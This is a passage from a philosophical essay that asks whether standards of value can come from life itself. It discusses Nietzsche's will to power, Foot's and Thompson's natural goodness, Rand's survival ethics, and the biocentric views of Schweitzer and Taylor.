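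Huddleston replies that the texts do not force us to this conclusion. He says that Nietzsche often uses "values" to mean the codes people have lived by, and then asks separately what those codes are worth. When Nietzsche says that human beings created values, he may mean only the codes, which people created just as they created money and museums. Someone as snobbish as Nietzsche is also unlikely to think that all tastes are equally good. Huddleston offers no theory to justify the ranking. He doubts that Nietzsche had one, and points out that scholars have credited Nietzsche with nearly every theory available.

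If Leiter is right, Nietzsche's ranking of lives depends on who does the ranking, so it is not objective even in the weak sense that Moore allowed for survival. If Huddleston is right, Nietzsche may have believed his ranking was correct but may have had no account of how it follows from what life is.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot took a position in between, arguing that Nietzsche was appealing to a common tendency to admire strong and independent people, much as we admire works of art. Leiter objects that Nietzsche thought the weak use morality to hold such people down, so he could hardly have expected to win the weak over. Leiter concedes that the weak might still admire the people they envy. But admiration would be a standard from outside an account based on life, because people can admire things that are not alive, such as cathedrals, in the same way.

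Nietzsche knew that philosophers easily read their own ideals into nature. In *Beyond Good and Evil* he mocks the Stoics, who claimed to live according to nature, for first imposing their morality on it. His marginal notes on Guyau suggest a similar complaint about Guyau's picture of life as generous and expansive. Maudemarie Clark asks how the will to power could escape the same charge. According to Leiter, she answers that Nietzsche did not think it could. His only published argument for extending the will to power to everything depends on an assumption about the will's causal power that he rejects elsewhere, and Clark thinks he is illustrating, with some irony, the habit he criticises.

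### The tyrant and the artist

In note 674 Nietzsche measures value by power that is both greater and "more organised". Organisation may give him his best chance of finding a standard of quality within life, because living bodies are organised too.

A tyrant might have drives with a total strength of 100 units. He puts 60 into conquest, and the other 40 go into drinking, jealousy and a need for affection, which interfere with his campaigns. A painter has only 50 units, but she puts 45 into her work and only 5 interfere with it. If we subtract the drives that obstruct the main aim from those that serve it, the tyrant has 20 units left and the painter has 40. The order among a person's drives would then be a fact about power, and an observer could check it by noting, for example, whether the tyrant calls off a siege because of a hangover or whether the painter starts work early each day.

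Robertson (2016), in *Nietzsche and Value*, finds a related idea in Nietzsche's account of flourishing. Someone with many conflicting drives achieves unity by bringing them under a governing set. The people Nietzsche admires redirect their unruly drives rather than weakening them, so that the whole has their combined strength. If the tyrant could turn his jealousy into vigilance and his need for affection into a talent for winning allies, he would have close to 100 units available for conquest.

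On this interpretation, though, order is good only because it makes more power available, so enough extra force will make up for disorder. A tyrant with 200 units of force, 130 of which serve his conquests and 70 of which obstruct them, has a net 60. He outranks the painter even though his inner conflicts are far worse. An executioner who puts 45 units into his work and has 5 against it ranks level with the painter.

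Order might instead count for its own sake, which fits some of Nietzsche's judgements better. He writes in a note of 1888 that a great man's higher nature does not lie in his effects, "even if he made the whole globe tremble". He also says in *Ecce Homo* that he stopped being a pessimist during the years of his lowest vitality, and he counts this as evidence of his underlying health.

But order by itself would favour people whom Nietzsche despised. Leiter mentions Kant, whom Nietzsche called a "catastrophic spider" and whose work was extraordinarily coherent over many years. A miser who subordinates every wish to saving money may be better ordered than Beethoven was. Nietzsche could answer that the miser has too little in him to put in order, and Robertson does describe the ideal as unity in diversity. We would then have to weigh the richness of a person's drives against their order, and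 the idea of life doesn't determine how. Suppose that the miser scores 3 for richness and 10 for order, and Beethoven scores 8 and 4. If we multiply the scores, Beethoven wins by 32 to 30, but if we add them, the miser wins by 13 to 12.

Whether a person's drives obstruct one another is therefore a fact about her power. Facts about her power don't determine how much order among her drives matters beyond its effect on that power, so anyone who gives order extra weight is adding an ideal.

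Robertson's reading also suggests that Nietzsche relied on a further standard. Robertson distinguishes flourishing from excellence, by which he means achievements that are great in their own right, such as those of art and thought. To flourish, a person needs to understand and master herself, set goals that express who she is, and reach them. This leaves the content of her goals largely open, so a grocer might flourish as fully as a poet. But Nietzsche's highest types must also achieve something excellent. Goethe then ranks above a flourishing grocer because of the quality of his work, which is judged by different standards from those used to judge an organism.

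Comparisons between societies need yet another principle. Thomas Hurka thinks Nietzsche would have us aim at the greatest perfection of the single best individual, or of the few best. Leiter finds this view more illuminating than the appeal to power. Suppose one society contains a person who scores 100 and 999 others who score 10 each, while another contains 1,000 people who score 60 each. On Hurka's principle, the first society is better because its best member scores higher. But if the scores measure power, the first has a total of 10,090 and the second 60,000, so someone who wanted as much power as possible would choose the second. Nietzsche wrote in note 681 that the many are only a means to stronger individuals, but he can't have derived that from the quantity of power alone.

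### Simmel and Rickert

Two German philosophers of the next generation argued that what Nietzsche admired could not come from life alone. Georg Simmel, the more sympathetic of the two, credited Nietzsche with finding life's purpose in its own tendency to increase, rather than in anything outside it, in his lectures on Schopenhauer and Nietzsche, published in 1907. In *The View of Life* (1918), he agreed that life is always "more life", since a living thing survives only by continually producing and taking in more. But he added that human life is also "more than life", because people make laws, proofs and works of art, which then have standards of their own. For example, we first used our eyes to find food and avoid danger, but a painter arranges her life around seeing.

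A violinist practising a Beethoven quartet is in the same position. The demands she tries to meet come from the music, and playing with more vigour may make the performance worse. If such work makes her life better, her vitality does not fully explain why.

A defender of Nietzsche can answer that making and mastering such works is the highest use of power. The composer gave form to material that resisted him, and the violinist gains control over her hands. The defender can add that we should judge the works by what they do for the living, as Nietzsche did when he described his objections to Wagner's music as physiological. This reply accounts for much of what Simmel describes, but it makes the value of a work depend entirely on its effects. A brisk march would then be as good as a late quartet if both invigorated their listeners equally, and few musicians would agree with that.

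In *The Philosophy of Life* (1920), Heinrich Rickert attacked the fashion for basing philosophy on life. He argued that biology, as a natural science, describes living things without judging them. A biologist can report that one organism is growing and another decaying. If she calls the first "ascending" and means that it is better, she has added a value judgment that does not come from biology. Rickert thought that mere life has no value of its own. It is a condition of everything else we value, and it becomes valuable through the culture it serves, including science and art.

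Rickert's argument about biology is persuasive, but his own view seems too severe. A child who dies at two has contributed nothing to science or art, but her two happy years were surely good for her.

Nietzsche's defender can also ask what Rickert's cultural values are worth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche’s Ethics* points out that Nietzsche asked the same question about morality. When a culture exhausts or sickens the people who serve it, we have good reason to object, and Rickert can't dismiss that objection by pointing to the culture's splendour. But we can object because sickness hurts people or keeps them from what they care about, without thinking that power is the measure of everything. If the defender insists that growth and strength are the standard, he still has to say what makes them good. He can't appeal to nature, since Nietzsche himself wrote that nature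 has no value until somebody gives it some.

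## Flourishing by the standard of the species: Foot, Thompson and Rand

Spencer, Ostwald and Nietzsche all looked for something that a better life contains more of, whether activity, energy or power. Philippa Foot argued instead, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), that each living thing does well or badly by the standard of its own kind. Cats are four-legged animals, so a cat with five legs has something wrong with it, just as a cat with three does. An oak needs roots deep enough to hold up a heavy tree, but roots twice as deep would not make it twice as good an oak.

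Philosophers call views of this sort neo-Aristotelian, after Aristotle's idea that the good of a living thing depends on what it is. Foot hoped to show that courage and honesty are good in human beings in the same way that strong roots are good in an oak. Lott (2018) reports in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* that Foot first planned to call the book *The Grammar of Goodness*. By "grammar" she meant the logical connections among judgements about living things.

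### Judgements about a kind

Foot took much of this logic from Michael Thompson, who had been her student. In *The Representation of Life*, an essay first published in 1995, Thompson considers the commentary in nature documentaries. A film shows one bobcat with three cubs, while the narrator explains that the female bobcat has two to four cubs in spring. If those cubs die of distemper, the film-maker can honestly use another family for the summer scenes, because the narrator is describing bobcats in general, not one litter. Statements like the narrator's, or "The wolf hunts in packs", are natural-history judgements.

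A natural-history judgement need not hold for all members of a kind, or even for most. Some wolves live alone, and most mayflies die long before they breed, but it is still true that the wolf hunts in packs and the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), Foot gave the example that human beings have 32 teeth, though very few of us do. These judgements also combine in a way that statistics do not. If 60 per cent of sparrows nest in hedges and 60 per cent sing before dawn, as few as 20 per cent may do both. But if *the sparrow* nests in hedges and *the sparrow* sings before dawn, the sparrow does both.

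Thompson argues that "the bobcat nurses her cubs" can't simply mean that bobcats do so unless something interferes, because we can't tell what counts as interference until we know how bobcats live. An unfed cub will die, yet nobody thinks that the mother's milk interferes with the cub's natural development. A caterpillar, by contrast, sets off alone and starts eating.

Thompson uses these judgements to derive a rule for identifying defects: if the S is F, and this S is not F, then this S is defective in that it is not F. The cat has four legs and Tibbles has three, so Tibbles has a defect. If we knew only that most cats have four legs, we could conclude only that Tibbles is unusual.

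Thompson also argues that we rely on natural-history judgements whenever we describe something as alive. Cell division is how a bacterium reproduces, but in a condor it is part of growth and self-maintenance. Someone watching a cell divide under a microscope could not tell which was happening without knowing what kind of creature the cell belonged to. If Thompson is right, the standard by which we judge a living thing is already present in our description of it, so the view has a better claim to have derived its standard from life than any measure of activity or energy does.

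He is much less hopeful about organisation, the other candidate for a standard of quality within life. He doubts that any single scale could show whether a university's administration is more highly organised than a Buick. A physical scale might do better, but an animal that has just died has lost very little of its physical order.

### From roots to promises

Foot turns these judgements into standards in two steps, which Voorhoeve sets out in the interview. She begins with the life cycle of a species, which for plants and animals consists mainly of growth, self-maintenance and reproduction. She then asks how members of the species do these things. Owls feed themselves by hunting at night, so an owl should be able to see in the dark. She told Philosophy Now that a gull should be able to pick out its own chick's call from the noise on the cliff.

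This is stricter than Thompson's rule as he states it. A field guide will mention the blue tit's patch of blue, so by Thompson's rule a blue tit without one is defective. Foot thought such a bird was merely rare, because as far as she knew the patch plays no part in the bird's life. A peacock without a bright tail is defective, though, since he needs the tail to attract a mate.

The standard depends on how the kind generally lives, not on what helps an animal on a particular occasion. Levy (2009) points out that a slow deer is defective even if, one morning, the swift deer runs ahead into a trap. Foot likewise thought that a predator in a zoo might be better off without its fierceness and still be defective for lacking it. She allowed the standard some flexibility, because foxes that move into towns need less speed than their ancestors did. A defect also doesn't have to harm the animal that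 has it. Levy mentions the honeybee that does not dance and the free-riding wolf, which eats with the pack but does not help with the hunt.

Human beings depend on one another at least as much as wolves do. A fisherman who lends his boat in spring relies on the borrower's promise to return it by autumn, and most of what people build, trade or plan requires this kind of trust. So a person who cannot keep promises has a defect like the free-riding wolf's, even if he benefits from it. Foot said that human beings need courage much as a plant needs strong roots.

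People can ask whether to do what their kind does, but wolves presumably can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) reports that Foot described this as a "sea change" in how we evaluate a species. An animal goes for a good thing it sees, whereas a human being goes for what he sees as good. She therefore sees vice as a defect in how a person responds to reasons, and we can blame him for it, though we can't blame him for being lame.

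In her late work, Foot discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who refused to serve in the SS and wrote to his family that he would rather die than stain his conscience. She held that his choice was rational, even though he may have strongly wanted to live and gained nothing by dying. Spencer could defend the choice only if it gave other people enough extra life to make up for the decades the boy lost. Foot can defend it without adding up years because she judges the boy's will, not how much life resulted from it.

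But judging the boy's will does not show how good his life was for him. Suppose another recruit joined the SS, survived the war and lived to eighty in comfort. Foot can say that the farm boy was the better human being, but that leaves open whether he had the better life. Similarly, a wolf that hunts properly may die of a kick from an elk while the free rider grows old. Anyone who uses the standard to rank lives therefore has to decide whether being a good member of one's kind is the same as living well.

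### Four ends, and what reason does to them

Rosalind Hursthouse gave the idea more structure in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). The parts and processes of a plant serve two ends, the survival of the individual and the continuance of the species. Animals that can feel have a third end, to be free from pain and to experience the enjoyments typical of their kind. Social animals have a fourth, the good functioning of the group. A good wolf is one whose body, behaviour and emotions serve these four ends in the way characteristic of wolves.

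The phrase "in the way characteristic of wolves" means that the four ends are not simply quantities to increase. A bear does not fall short by hunting alone, because that is how bears hunt. But a wolf that left the pack would not be living as wolves do, even if it somehow caught more food.

Human beings pose a problem for this scheme because they have no single way of getting food or bringing up children. Hursthouse answers that our characteristic way is to do such things rationally, in whatever way we can rightly see that we have reason to. A woman with good reasons not to have children is therefore not defective for having none, although she does nothing directly for the second end.

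Hursthouse's account depends heavily on the word "rightly". Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2* summarises the philosopher John Hare's objection that her account does not explain why some dispositions to pursue the four ends are good and others are not. One village might secure its food and its children's future by trading with its neighbours, and another by robbing them. If both prosper, both achieve survival, offspring, enjoyment and a harmonious group. Hursthouse would say that the robbers are wrong about what they have reason to do, which is surely true, but the four ends do not show that they are wrong.

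### Telling two lives apart

The standard clearly distinguishes better lives from worse ones in many cases. Two wolves may live for nine years, eat the same amount and run the same distance, but if only one of them helps with the hunt, the other is defective. It also handles the case of Nagel's brain-injured man easily, since adult human beings talk and make plans and he no longer can.

The midwife and the copyist are harder to separate. The copyist is healthy, keeps her promises and brings up her children well, so she does not obviously fail any standard for human bodies or characters. A defender could add that human beings do work that has some point, so her working life lacks something proper to her kind. This is plausible, but people also spend whole evenings on games of patience, and we could not learn from a survey of human habits which of these facts belongs in the description of our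 kind and which is like the blue tit's patch.

### Functions and natural selection

Because we must choose among such facts, critics have looked to biology for an independent way to identify functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* compares a vice, as Foot understands it, to a defective heart valve, because in each case something fails to perform its function in the organism's life. It adds that evolutionary theory rejects any purpose in evolution itself but does not automatically rule out functions in living things. One common view is that a trait's function is whatever it did for past members of the species that caused natural selection to preserve it. On this view, the function of hearts is to pump blood because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants.

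This view of function would give Foot facts that do not depend on anyone's ethics, but they would often be the wrong facts. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, and the mothers then become fertile again sooner. If natural selection preserved this habit for that reason, killing cubs is one of a male lion's functions, and a male that spared them would be defective. Most people can accept that about lions. But suppose one man fathers twelve children by deceit and abandons them all, and eight survive, while another man brings up three children with great care. If reproductive success sets the standard, the first man has done better, because he has eight surviving children and the other has three. A nun who spends her life nursing the sick has no success by that measure unless her work helps her relatives have children. Foot thought that people can flourish without having children,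 so she could not accept this standard.

Her defenders reply that a life form, the way of living that natural-history judgements describe, is not an evolutionary concept. Thompson writes that judgements about what a part is for have nothing to do with natural selection and are in no sense hypotheses about the past. For example, a frog's heart contracts to circulate the blood, an explanation William Harvey could have given two centuries before Darwin. According to Woodford (2016), Darwinian philosophers who accept that organisms really have purposes trace them to natural selection, whereas Foot and Thompson find them in the pattern of the life cycle.

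This reply is right about how people talk, but it leaves open whether biology has any use for such functions. *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness* (2019) argues that it does, using the organisational account of function, on which a part has a function if it helps maintain the organism that in turn maintains the part. A heart pumps blood to the whole body, including the heart's own muscle, and we can observe this without knowing anything about the animal's ancestors.

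The organisational account makes Foot's position more scientifically respectable, and it does not imply that the nun is defective for having no children. It is less clear that the account can support her view of justice. A free-riding wolf and a successful swindler both maintain themselves very well. To find fault with them, we would have to treat the pack or the society as the thing that needs maintaining. But slave-owning societies have also maintained themselves for centuries, partly through the cruelty of overseers.

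### Who writes the natural history of human beings?

A botanist can discover what oaks need by studying oaks, without making moral judgements. If we study human beings in the same way, we will find that they keep promises, care for the sick and make music, but also that they lie when it benefits them, despise foreigners and go to war. Tim Lewens, a philosopher of biology, objected in 2020 that it is unclear what makes some natural-history judgements true and competing ones false. The objection is especially serious for human beings because the answer affects which people count as defective. A cheat is defective if "the human being keeps promises" is true, but if the true judgement is "the human being keeps promises only when somebody is watching", the unfailingly honest person departs from the form.

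Foot would ask which of these habits people need, and the answer settles some cases. Babies do badly without affection and conversation, however well we feed them, so a way of life that denied them both would be bad for human beings whatever its members thought of it. Such facts limit what can count as human flourishing, and they don't depend on ethical theory. They still leave many ways of life open. People need some cooperation and trust, but a clan that is loyal to its members and merciless to everyone else can have plenty of both.

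Thompson acknowledges this difficulty in an appendix on Foot. He grants that there might be a species for which Thomas Hobbes was right, whose members reason soundly when they act only on long-term self-interest. Foot claims that we belong to a different sort of species, whose members reason soundly only if they also give weight to justice and kindness. Thompson denies that anyone could discover this by studying human life from outside, however closely. He says that we know it "from inside", and that our treating justice as a reason is part of what makes us the species we are. He concludes that our confidence in such reasons must at some level be groundless. In a later lecture, *Apprehending Human Form* (2007), he argues more generally against an exaggerated empiricism about how we know our own form of life.

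The opposing objection is that Foot and Thompson have chosen the list of human goods on ethical grounds and then called it the human life form. They can fairly answer that humans reflect ethically, so a standard found by reflection still comes from human life. This is a better answer than Ostwald could give when he brought in willingness, because reasoning is part of the life that Foot wants to assess. But people who reflect can reach different conceptions of human life. Thompson himself counts Nietzsche, to some extent, among those who accept that sound human reasoning looks beyond the agent's existing aims but who conceive of human life differently. Foot calls kindness a virtue and Nietzsche calls it a symptom of decline, and both are judging from within human life. Appealing to the human life form can't settle their dispute, because they disagree about what that form is.

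Recent work has sharpened this problem without removing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Foot, substantially revised in August 2026, now presents her view as a thesis about rationality, on which nature guides how we should reason but does not directly determine what we should do. It adds that people should make their conception of human life explicit and subject it to rational criticism. This is sensible, but if reasoning can correct our picture of the human form, that picture cannot also be the independent test of whether we have reasoned well. Eckert (2025) argues that an ethics of this kind, which Foot aimed to provide, needs a consistent philosophy of nature if its standards are to count as natural. Thompson's defence makes this harder to achieve, because it protects the human life form from awkward biological discoveries by making our most important knowledge of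 it depend on something other than observation.

So the view only partly derives value from life. The idea that a living thing can be defective as a member of its kind seems to come from thinking about life, and the particular standards for oaks and owls come from it too. For human beings, some standards come from facts about our needs, but the most contested ones come from ethical judgement.

### The flourishing oyster

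The standard also doesn't let us compare individuals of different species. Schwartz (2017) quotes Foot's definition of natural goodness as "intrinsic or 'autonomous' goodness", which depends on how an individual relates to the life form of its species. We can therefore say that one oyster is in better condition than another, or that one person is braver than another, but not that a flourishing person is doing better than a flourishing oyster.

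Scoring each life against the standard for its species would not help us compare lives across species. Suppose an oyster meets ten out of ten standards for oysters and Haydn meets nine out of ten for human beings, because he has lost some teeth. It would be absurd to conclude that the oyster's life is better. A perfect mark in a swimming test does not show that the swimmer did better than a student who got 90 per cent in medicine. For the same reason, Foot's standard cannot guide the soul in Crisp's story, who is choosing which kind to belong to, because the standard applies only once that choice is made.

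Foot's theory does not rank species, but this is not a fault, since she did not claim to rank them. She told Voorhoeve that she could never get her feet on the ground with ideas such as "the best state of affairs". But anyone who wants to compare a meadow with a city, or a short human life with a long oyster life, needs another theory.

Thompson imagines that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical copy of him. Because the copy has no species, nothing settles whether its arms are sound arms or badly deformed legs. Thompson concludes that it has no arms and is not alive. Many readers will find this hard to believe, since the copy would scream if it were injured. If it could suffer, its life could go well or badly without any life form to supply the standard.

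### Rand's argument from survival

Ayn Rand (1905–1982), a Russian-born American novelist, also took the life proper to a rational being as her standard, but unlike Foot, she tried to derive it from survival. In *The Objectivist Ethics*, an essay named after her philosophy, Objectivism, Rand (1964) defines a value as whatever one acts to gain or keep. Something can be a value only to someone who faces an alternative, and in her view the fundamental alternative is between existing and not existing. Matter changes its form but never ceases to exist, whereas an organism has to keep acting or it will die. Rand concludes that only living things can have values, and that each organism's ultimate value is its own life, so that whatever furthers that life is good and whatever threatens it is evil.

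To support this, she asks the reader to imagine an immortal robot that moves and acts but cannot be damaged or changed. She says it could have no values because it would have nothing to gain or lose.

The philosopher Robert Nozick, who shared many of Rand's political conclusions, criticised her argument in *On the Randian Argument* (1971). According to Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), he asked whether someone could program a machine to value states of affairs that do not affect it. An indestructible robot might keep a rose garden in flower. If drought killed the roses, the robot would have failed at something even though it was unharmed. Rand would say that the robot has no real stake in the roses, but that assumes what she set out to show, that only one's own survival can give one a stake in anything. The same blog replies on her behalf that her lack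 of a proof is irrelevant, since nobody can prove any position. Even if that is so, it does not answer Nozick's objection, because the robot gardener is a counterexample to her claim.

Huemer's *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* finds a similar fault at the start of Rand's argument. Rand assumes that every value is a value *to* someone. Some of her opponents think that certain things are good without having to be good for anyone, and she gives them no reason to change their minds.

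Even if only living things can have values, life need not be the highest value. Recovering from pneumonia is good and requires catching it first, but that does not make pneumonia good. Check Your Premises, a website about Rand's philosophy, quotes the related objection that a person could accept that values require life and still regard her survival as a means, for instance to the greater glory of God. She would need to stay alive for now, but she would have a reason to die if martyrdom served God better.

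### "Survival qua man"

If survival were Rand's whole standard, the midwife and the copyist would tie, as they do on a count of years. But Rand argues that human beings lack the instincts that guide other animals and live by reason, so the standard for them is "man's survival *qua* man", meaning survival as a human being. She means the conditions and goals that a rational being requires over a whole lifetime, and she excludes merely physical survival. She also denies that doing a job without thought counts as productive work. Her standard for work is the fullest and most purposeful use of one's mind, whatever one's ability or the scale of the work. Copying figures that will be burned leaves very little room for purpose, so the midwife's life ranks higher by this standard.

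It is unclear whether Rand has derived this higher standard or merely added it. She argues that people who live by force or fraud depend on victims who think and produce, and that they destroy both their victims and themselves. As evidence she offers "any criminal or any dictatorship". But Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years and died at 82. Even if honest people live to 75 on average and criminals to 68, the seven-year advantage gives an embezzler careful enough to reach 90 no reason to be honest.

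Rand also suggests that a way of life cannot be right if it works only because other people live differently. In a reply to Nozick, Check Your Premises quotes him as finding this argument "difficult to make precise". A surgeon, for example, can live by surgery only because other people grow food, yet nobody calls her a parasite. Rand's defenders can answer that the surgeon and the farmer both follow the rule of producing something and trading it, whereas a thief cannot want everyone to live by theft. This answer is reasonable, but it requires us to describe each way of life at the right level of generality. It also appeals to a rule that everyone could follow, and an individual's survival does not depend on whether everyone could follow the same rule.

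Rand's followers disagree about what she meant. Some read her as saying that literal survival is the standard and that her virtues are the most reliable way to survive over a lifetime. Others, including Douglas Rasmussen, Douglas Den Uyl and Roderick Long, think the standard has to be flourishing. They argue that survival alone cannot justify much of what Rand admired, such as productivity, art and a refusal to use force against others.

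The two readings differ over the farm boy who refused to join the SS. Rand would probably have admired him, since she has only contempt for people who will obey any thug for the sake of "survival at any price". On the flourishing reading, she could say that he preferred to die as a human being rather than live as something less. On the survival reading, he seems to have made a mistake, because keeping to his principles led at once to his death and left no later years in which they could benefit him. The flourishing reading gives the better verdict, but Rand's argument from the alternative between existence and non-existence does not support that reading, because a concentration camp guard exists just as much as an honest farmer does.

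Both readings face a further problem. Rand says that a person has to hold his life as a value by choice. Moen, in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, points out that this fits badly with her claim that values are objective and binding, since it is unclear what they require of someone who does not choose to live. He examines solutions by four of Rand's interpreters and finds none satisfactory. He distinguishes the claim that life is the ultimate purpose of valuing from the claim that it is the ultimate standard of practical reasoning, and defends only the second.

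Rand, much like Foot, still has to say what her standard consists of. In *"Man's Life" as the Standard of Value in the Ethics of Aristotle and Ayn Rand*, Salmieri (2026) finds that although both philosophers took human life as their standard, their different conceptions of it led to differences in their ethics and politics. Aristotle thought that the highest activity of a rational animal was contemplation, while Rand thought that the central purpose of a rational life was productive work. A scholar who lives on an inheritance and spends his days contemplating the heavens comes close to the best human life by Aristotle's standard, but Rand's assessment would depend on what he produces.

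## The worth of every living thing: Schweitzer, Taylor and later biocentric ethics

Foot could leave people and oysters unranked, because she judged each living thing only by the standard of its own kind. Biocentrists, who hold that every living thing counts morally for its own sake, can't avoid the comparison so easily. Living things eat, infect and crowd out one another, so a biocentrist has to choose between members of different species whenever she weeds a garden or takes an antibiotic. She needs to know whether they all count equally and, if not, what makes one count for more.

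### Schweitzer's eagle

Albert Schweitzer (1875–1965), a theologian and organist from Alsace, retrained as a doctor and founded a hospital at Lambaréné, in what is now Gabon. He based his ethics of reverence for life on a thought he believed anyone could have about themselves, that they are life that wants to live, among other life that wants to live. In a passage reprinted as *Reverence For Life* (2002), he counts only maintaining and promoting life as good, and condemns all destruction of life as evil, whatever the circumstances.

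Schweitzer refused to distinguish "higher and lower, more precious and less precious lives" (quoted in Barsam, *The Fellowship of Life*). He thought that when we grade living things we judge only how close they seem to us, and that nobody can know what importance another organism has in itself. But if nobody can know how much a beetle matters, nobody can know that it matters as much as a person, so the argument supports withholding judgment about rank rather than treating all lives as equal.

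Schweitzer still had to choose between lives. In his autobiography he tells of buying a young fish eagle to save it from the people who had caught it. He then had to either let it starve or kill small fish for it every day. He fed it, and found it hard each day to sacrifice one life to another on his own responsibility. If the eagle ate five fish a day, it would eat more than 1,800 in a year, so someone who gave every life equal weight and added them up would have let it starve. That person would also not have treated sleeping sickness, although Schweitzer did. If a patient has five litres of blood with 1,000 parasites in each millilitre, the cure kills five million parasites.

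Schweitzer says that at times we have to "decide arbitrarily" which lives to save. His clearest rule is that we may kill only when we have to. A farmer may mow a thousand flowers to feed his cows, but on the way home he should not idly knock the head off one flower by the road. Because this rule ranks reasons for killing rather than lives, Schweitzer could not use it to decide whether to spare the fish or the eagle.

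Schweitzer might have answered that the eagle was in his care. A mother can feed her own child first without thinking that child is worth more than her neighbour's. This explains his choice about the eagle fairly well, and perhaps his choice about the patients too, but something other than care must limit what we may do for those in our care. A zookeeper who looks after a crocodile may not kill a person to feed it. Schweitzer also always saved the patient and killed the parasites, and such consistent choices are hardly arbitrary.

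Martin (1993), in *Rethinking Reverence for Life*, admires much in this ethics but criticises its "excessive subjectivity" and "guilt mongering". Schweitzer would have accepted some of the guilt. According to Le Regard Libre's *Albert Schweitzer, precursor of respect for animals*, he did not think that ethics should resolve such conflicts for people, and he hated the idea of an ethics that soothed his conscience. This attitude is coherent, and perhaps admirable in a doctor, but it means that a colleague who let the eagle starve and felt equally bad about it would have followed reverence for life just as well.

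### Taylor's equal worth

The American philosopher Paul Taylor wanted an ethics that did settle conflicts. *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (Taylor, 1981) outlines a theory with three parts: an attitude of respect for nature, a set of beliefs that support the attitude, and rules of conduct. Taylor developed the theory in his book *Respect for Nature* (2011), first published in 1986.

Taylor calls each organism a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its growth, repair and behaviour all tend to keep it alive and enable it to reproduce. It therefore has a good of its own, whether or not it is aware of anything. A drought is bad for an oak, for example, even though the oak feels nothing. Taylor holds that anyone who sees organisms this way, and sees humans as one species among many, will recognise equal inherent worth in them all. As Hettinger explains in *Paul Taylor's "Respect for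 Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, this worth belongs to individual organisms and not to species or ecosystems, because Taylor thinks that only individuals are alive.

Taylor argues for equality mostly by arguing against human superiority. People reason better than cheetahs, but speed matters as much to a cheetah's life as reason does to a human's, and Taylor sees no neutral ground for treating either ability as the mark of greater worth. This is a good argument against complacency about human superiority, but it doesn't establish equality, because the worth of different organisms may be impossible to compare. Taylor needs to rule out that possibility.

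### A museum in the wood

Taylor offers five priority principles for conflicts between people and other organisms. Suppose a town wants to clear two hectares of wild woodland, including 600 trees, to build an art museum.

The principle of self-defence lets people kill organisms that threaten their lives or basic health if they have no less harmful way to protect themselves. It does not apply here because the trees threaten nobody.

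The principle of proportionality forbids sacrificing the basic interests of other organisms, such as life and health, to non-basic human interests that are incompatible with respect for nature. Hettinger's lecture notes, *Duties and Priority Principles of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*, give the example of slaughtering elephants to make piano keys from their tusks. Looking at paintings is also a non-basic interest, but it involves no contempt for trees, so this principle does not forbid the museum.

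The principle of minimum wrong applies to the museum. It allows people to pursue important non-basic interests, even when this kills other organisms, if they would still think the aim worth pursuing after fully adopting an attitude of respect for nature, and if no other way of achieving it would do less harm. The town should therefore look for a derelict site first, or build upwards to save trees.

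The principle of distributive justice applies when basic interests are at stake on both sides, so it does not cover the museum. Taylor applies it to food. Although he does not think a cow is worth more than a cabbage, he favors a vegetarian diet because growing vegetables for people takes much less land than growing fodder for animals that people eat. This leaves more of the Earth for everything else.

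Finally, the principle of restitutive justice requires the town to make amends, for instance by permanently protecting another wood. Hettinger asks whether such restitution goes to individuals or to a species. This is a good question for a theory on which only individuals have worth, because the 600 trees that the town wronged are dead and cannot be compensated.

The instruction to do the least harm is also hard to follow. Suppose the only other site is a meadow with two million grass plants. If every organism has equal worth and the town has to minimise the number it kills, it should apparently clear the wood. A gram of soil may contain a billion bacteria, so the town would end up choosing its site by counting microbes. Davion (2006), in *Itch Scratching, Patio Building, and Pesky Flies*, concludes that biocentrism about individuals is of no practical help to policymakers.

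### Basic and non-basic interests

If the town goes ahead, it will kill 600 trees so that people can look at pictures. Taylor would never let it kill 600 people for the same purpose, however much land it protected afterwards. French (1995), in *Against Biospherical Egalitarianism*, objects that Taylor and the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess both proclaim that species are equal, then resort to ranking them when they have to settle conflicts.

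Taylor's ranking rests largely on the distinction between basic and non-basic interests, which facts about life only partly determine. A biologist can discover that a tree needs water, light and sound bark. For human beings, however, Taylor defines basic interests as whatever rational and informed people would value as essential to their existence as persons, which includes liberty as well as food. Which human interests are basic therefore depends on what people think and care about.

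Biology helps even less in deciding which non-basic interests justify killing. Suppose a developer proposes a casino on the same two hectares, with the same number of visitors and the same electricity bill. The casino would harm the trees exactly as much as the museum would. If Taylor allows the museum and forbids the casino, he must be relying on the importance of art to a civilisation, which may be a sensible standard but does not come from biology.

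A defender could say that people have moral rights in a sense that plants do not. Taylor agrees but denies that these rights automatically give human claims priority. In any case, people have these rights because they are persons, which is a fact about their minds.

Sterba (1995), in *From Biocentric Individualism to Biocentric Pluralism*, revises Taylor's theory to avoid such criticisms. In his version, people may kill other organisms to meet their own basic needs, because morality does not require them to sacrifice themselves, but not for luxuries. This is easier to reconcile with equal worth, since the same exemption could apply to a member of any species. The rule against killing for luxuries also seems to forbid building the museum, and many roads, gardens and concert halls.

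### Varner, Attfield and Agar

Other biocentrists accept that some organisms count for more. Varner's *In Nature's Interests* holds that all living things have interests, but that the lives of organisms with conscious desires take priority over the lives of those without. Varner also gives priority to ground projects, the long-term aims that give a person a reason to go on living. He holds that these are very inclusive interests and that only humans have them. For example, a midwife might spend thirty years trying to make childbirth safe in her district. Her project is inclusive because it requires her to satisfy hundreds of smaller desires, such as passing her exams and getting a car that starts in winter.

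Varner's ranking discriminates between lives, including those of different species. It can also distinguish the midwife from the copyist, as long as the copyist works only for her wages. But inclusiveness alone could not place people above oaks, because an oak's interest in surviving includes its interests in water, light, healthy roots and much else. That interest ranks below the midwife's project because the oak wants nothing, so Varner's ranking depends on a fact about mind.

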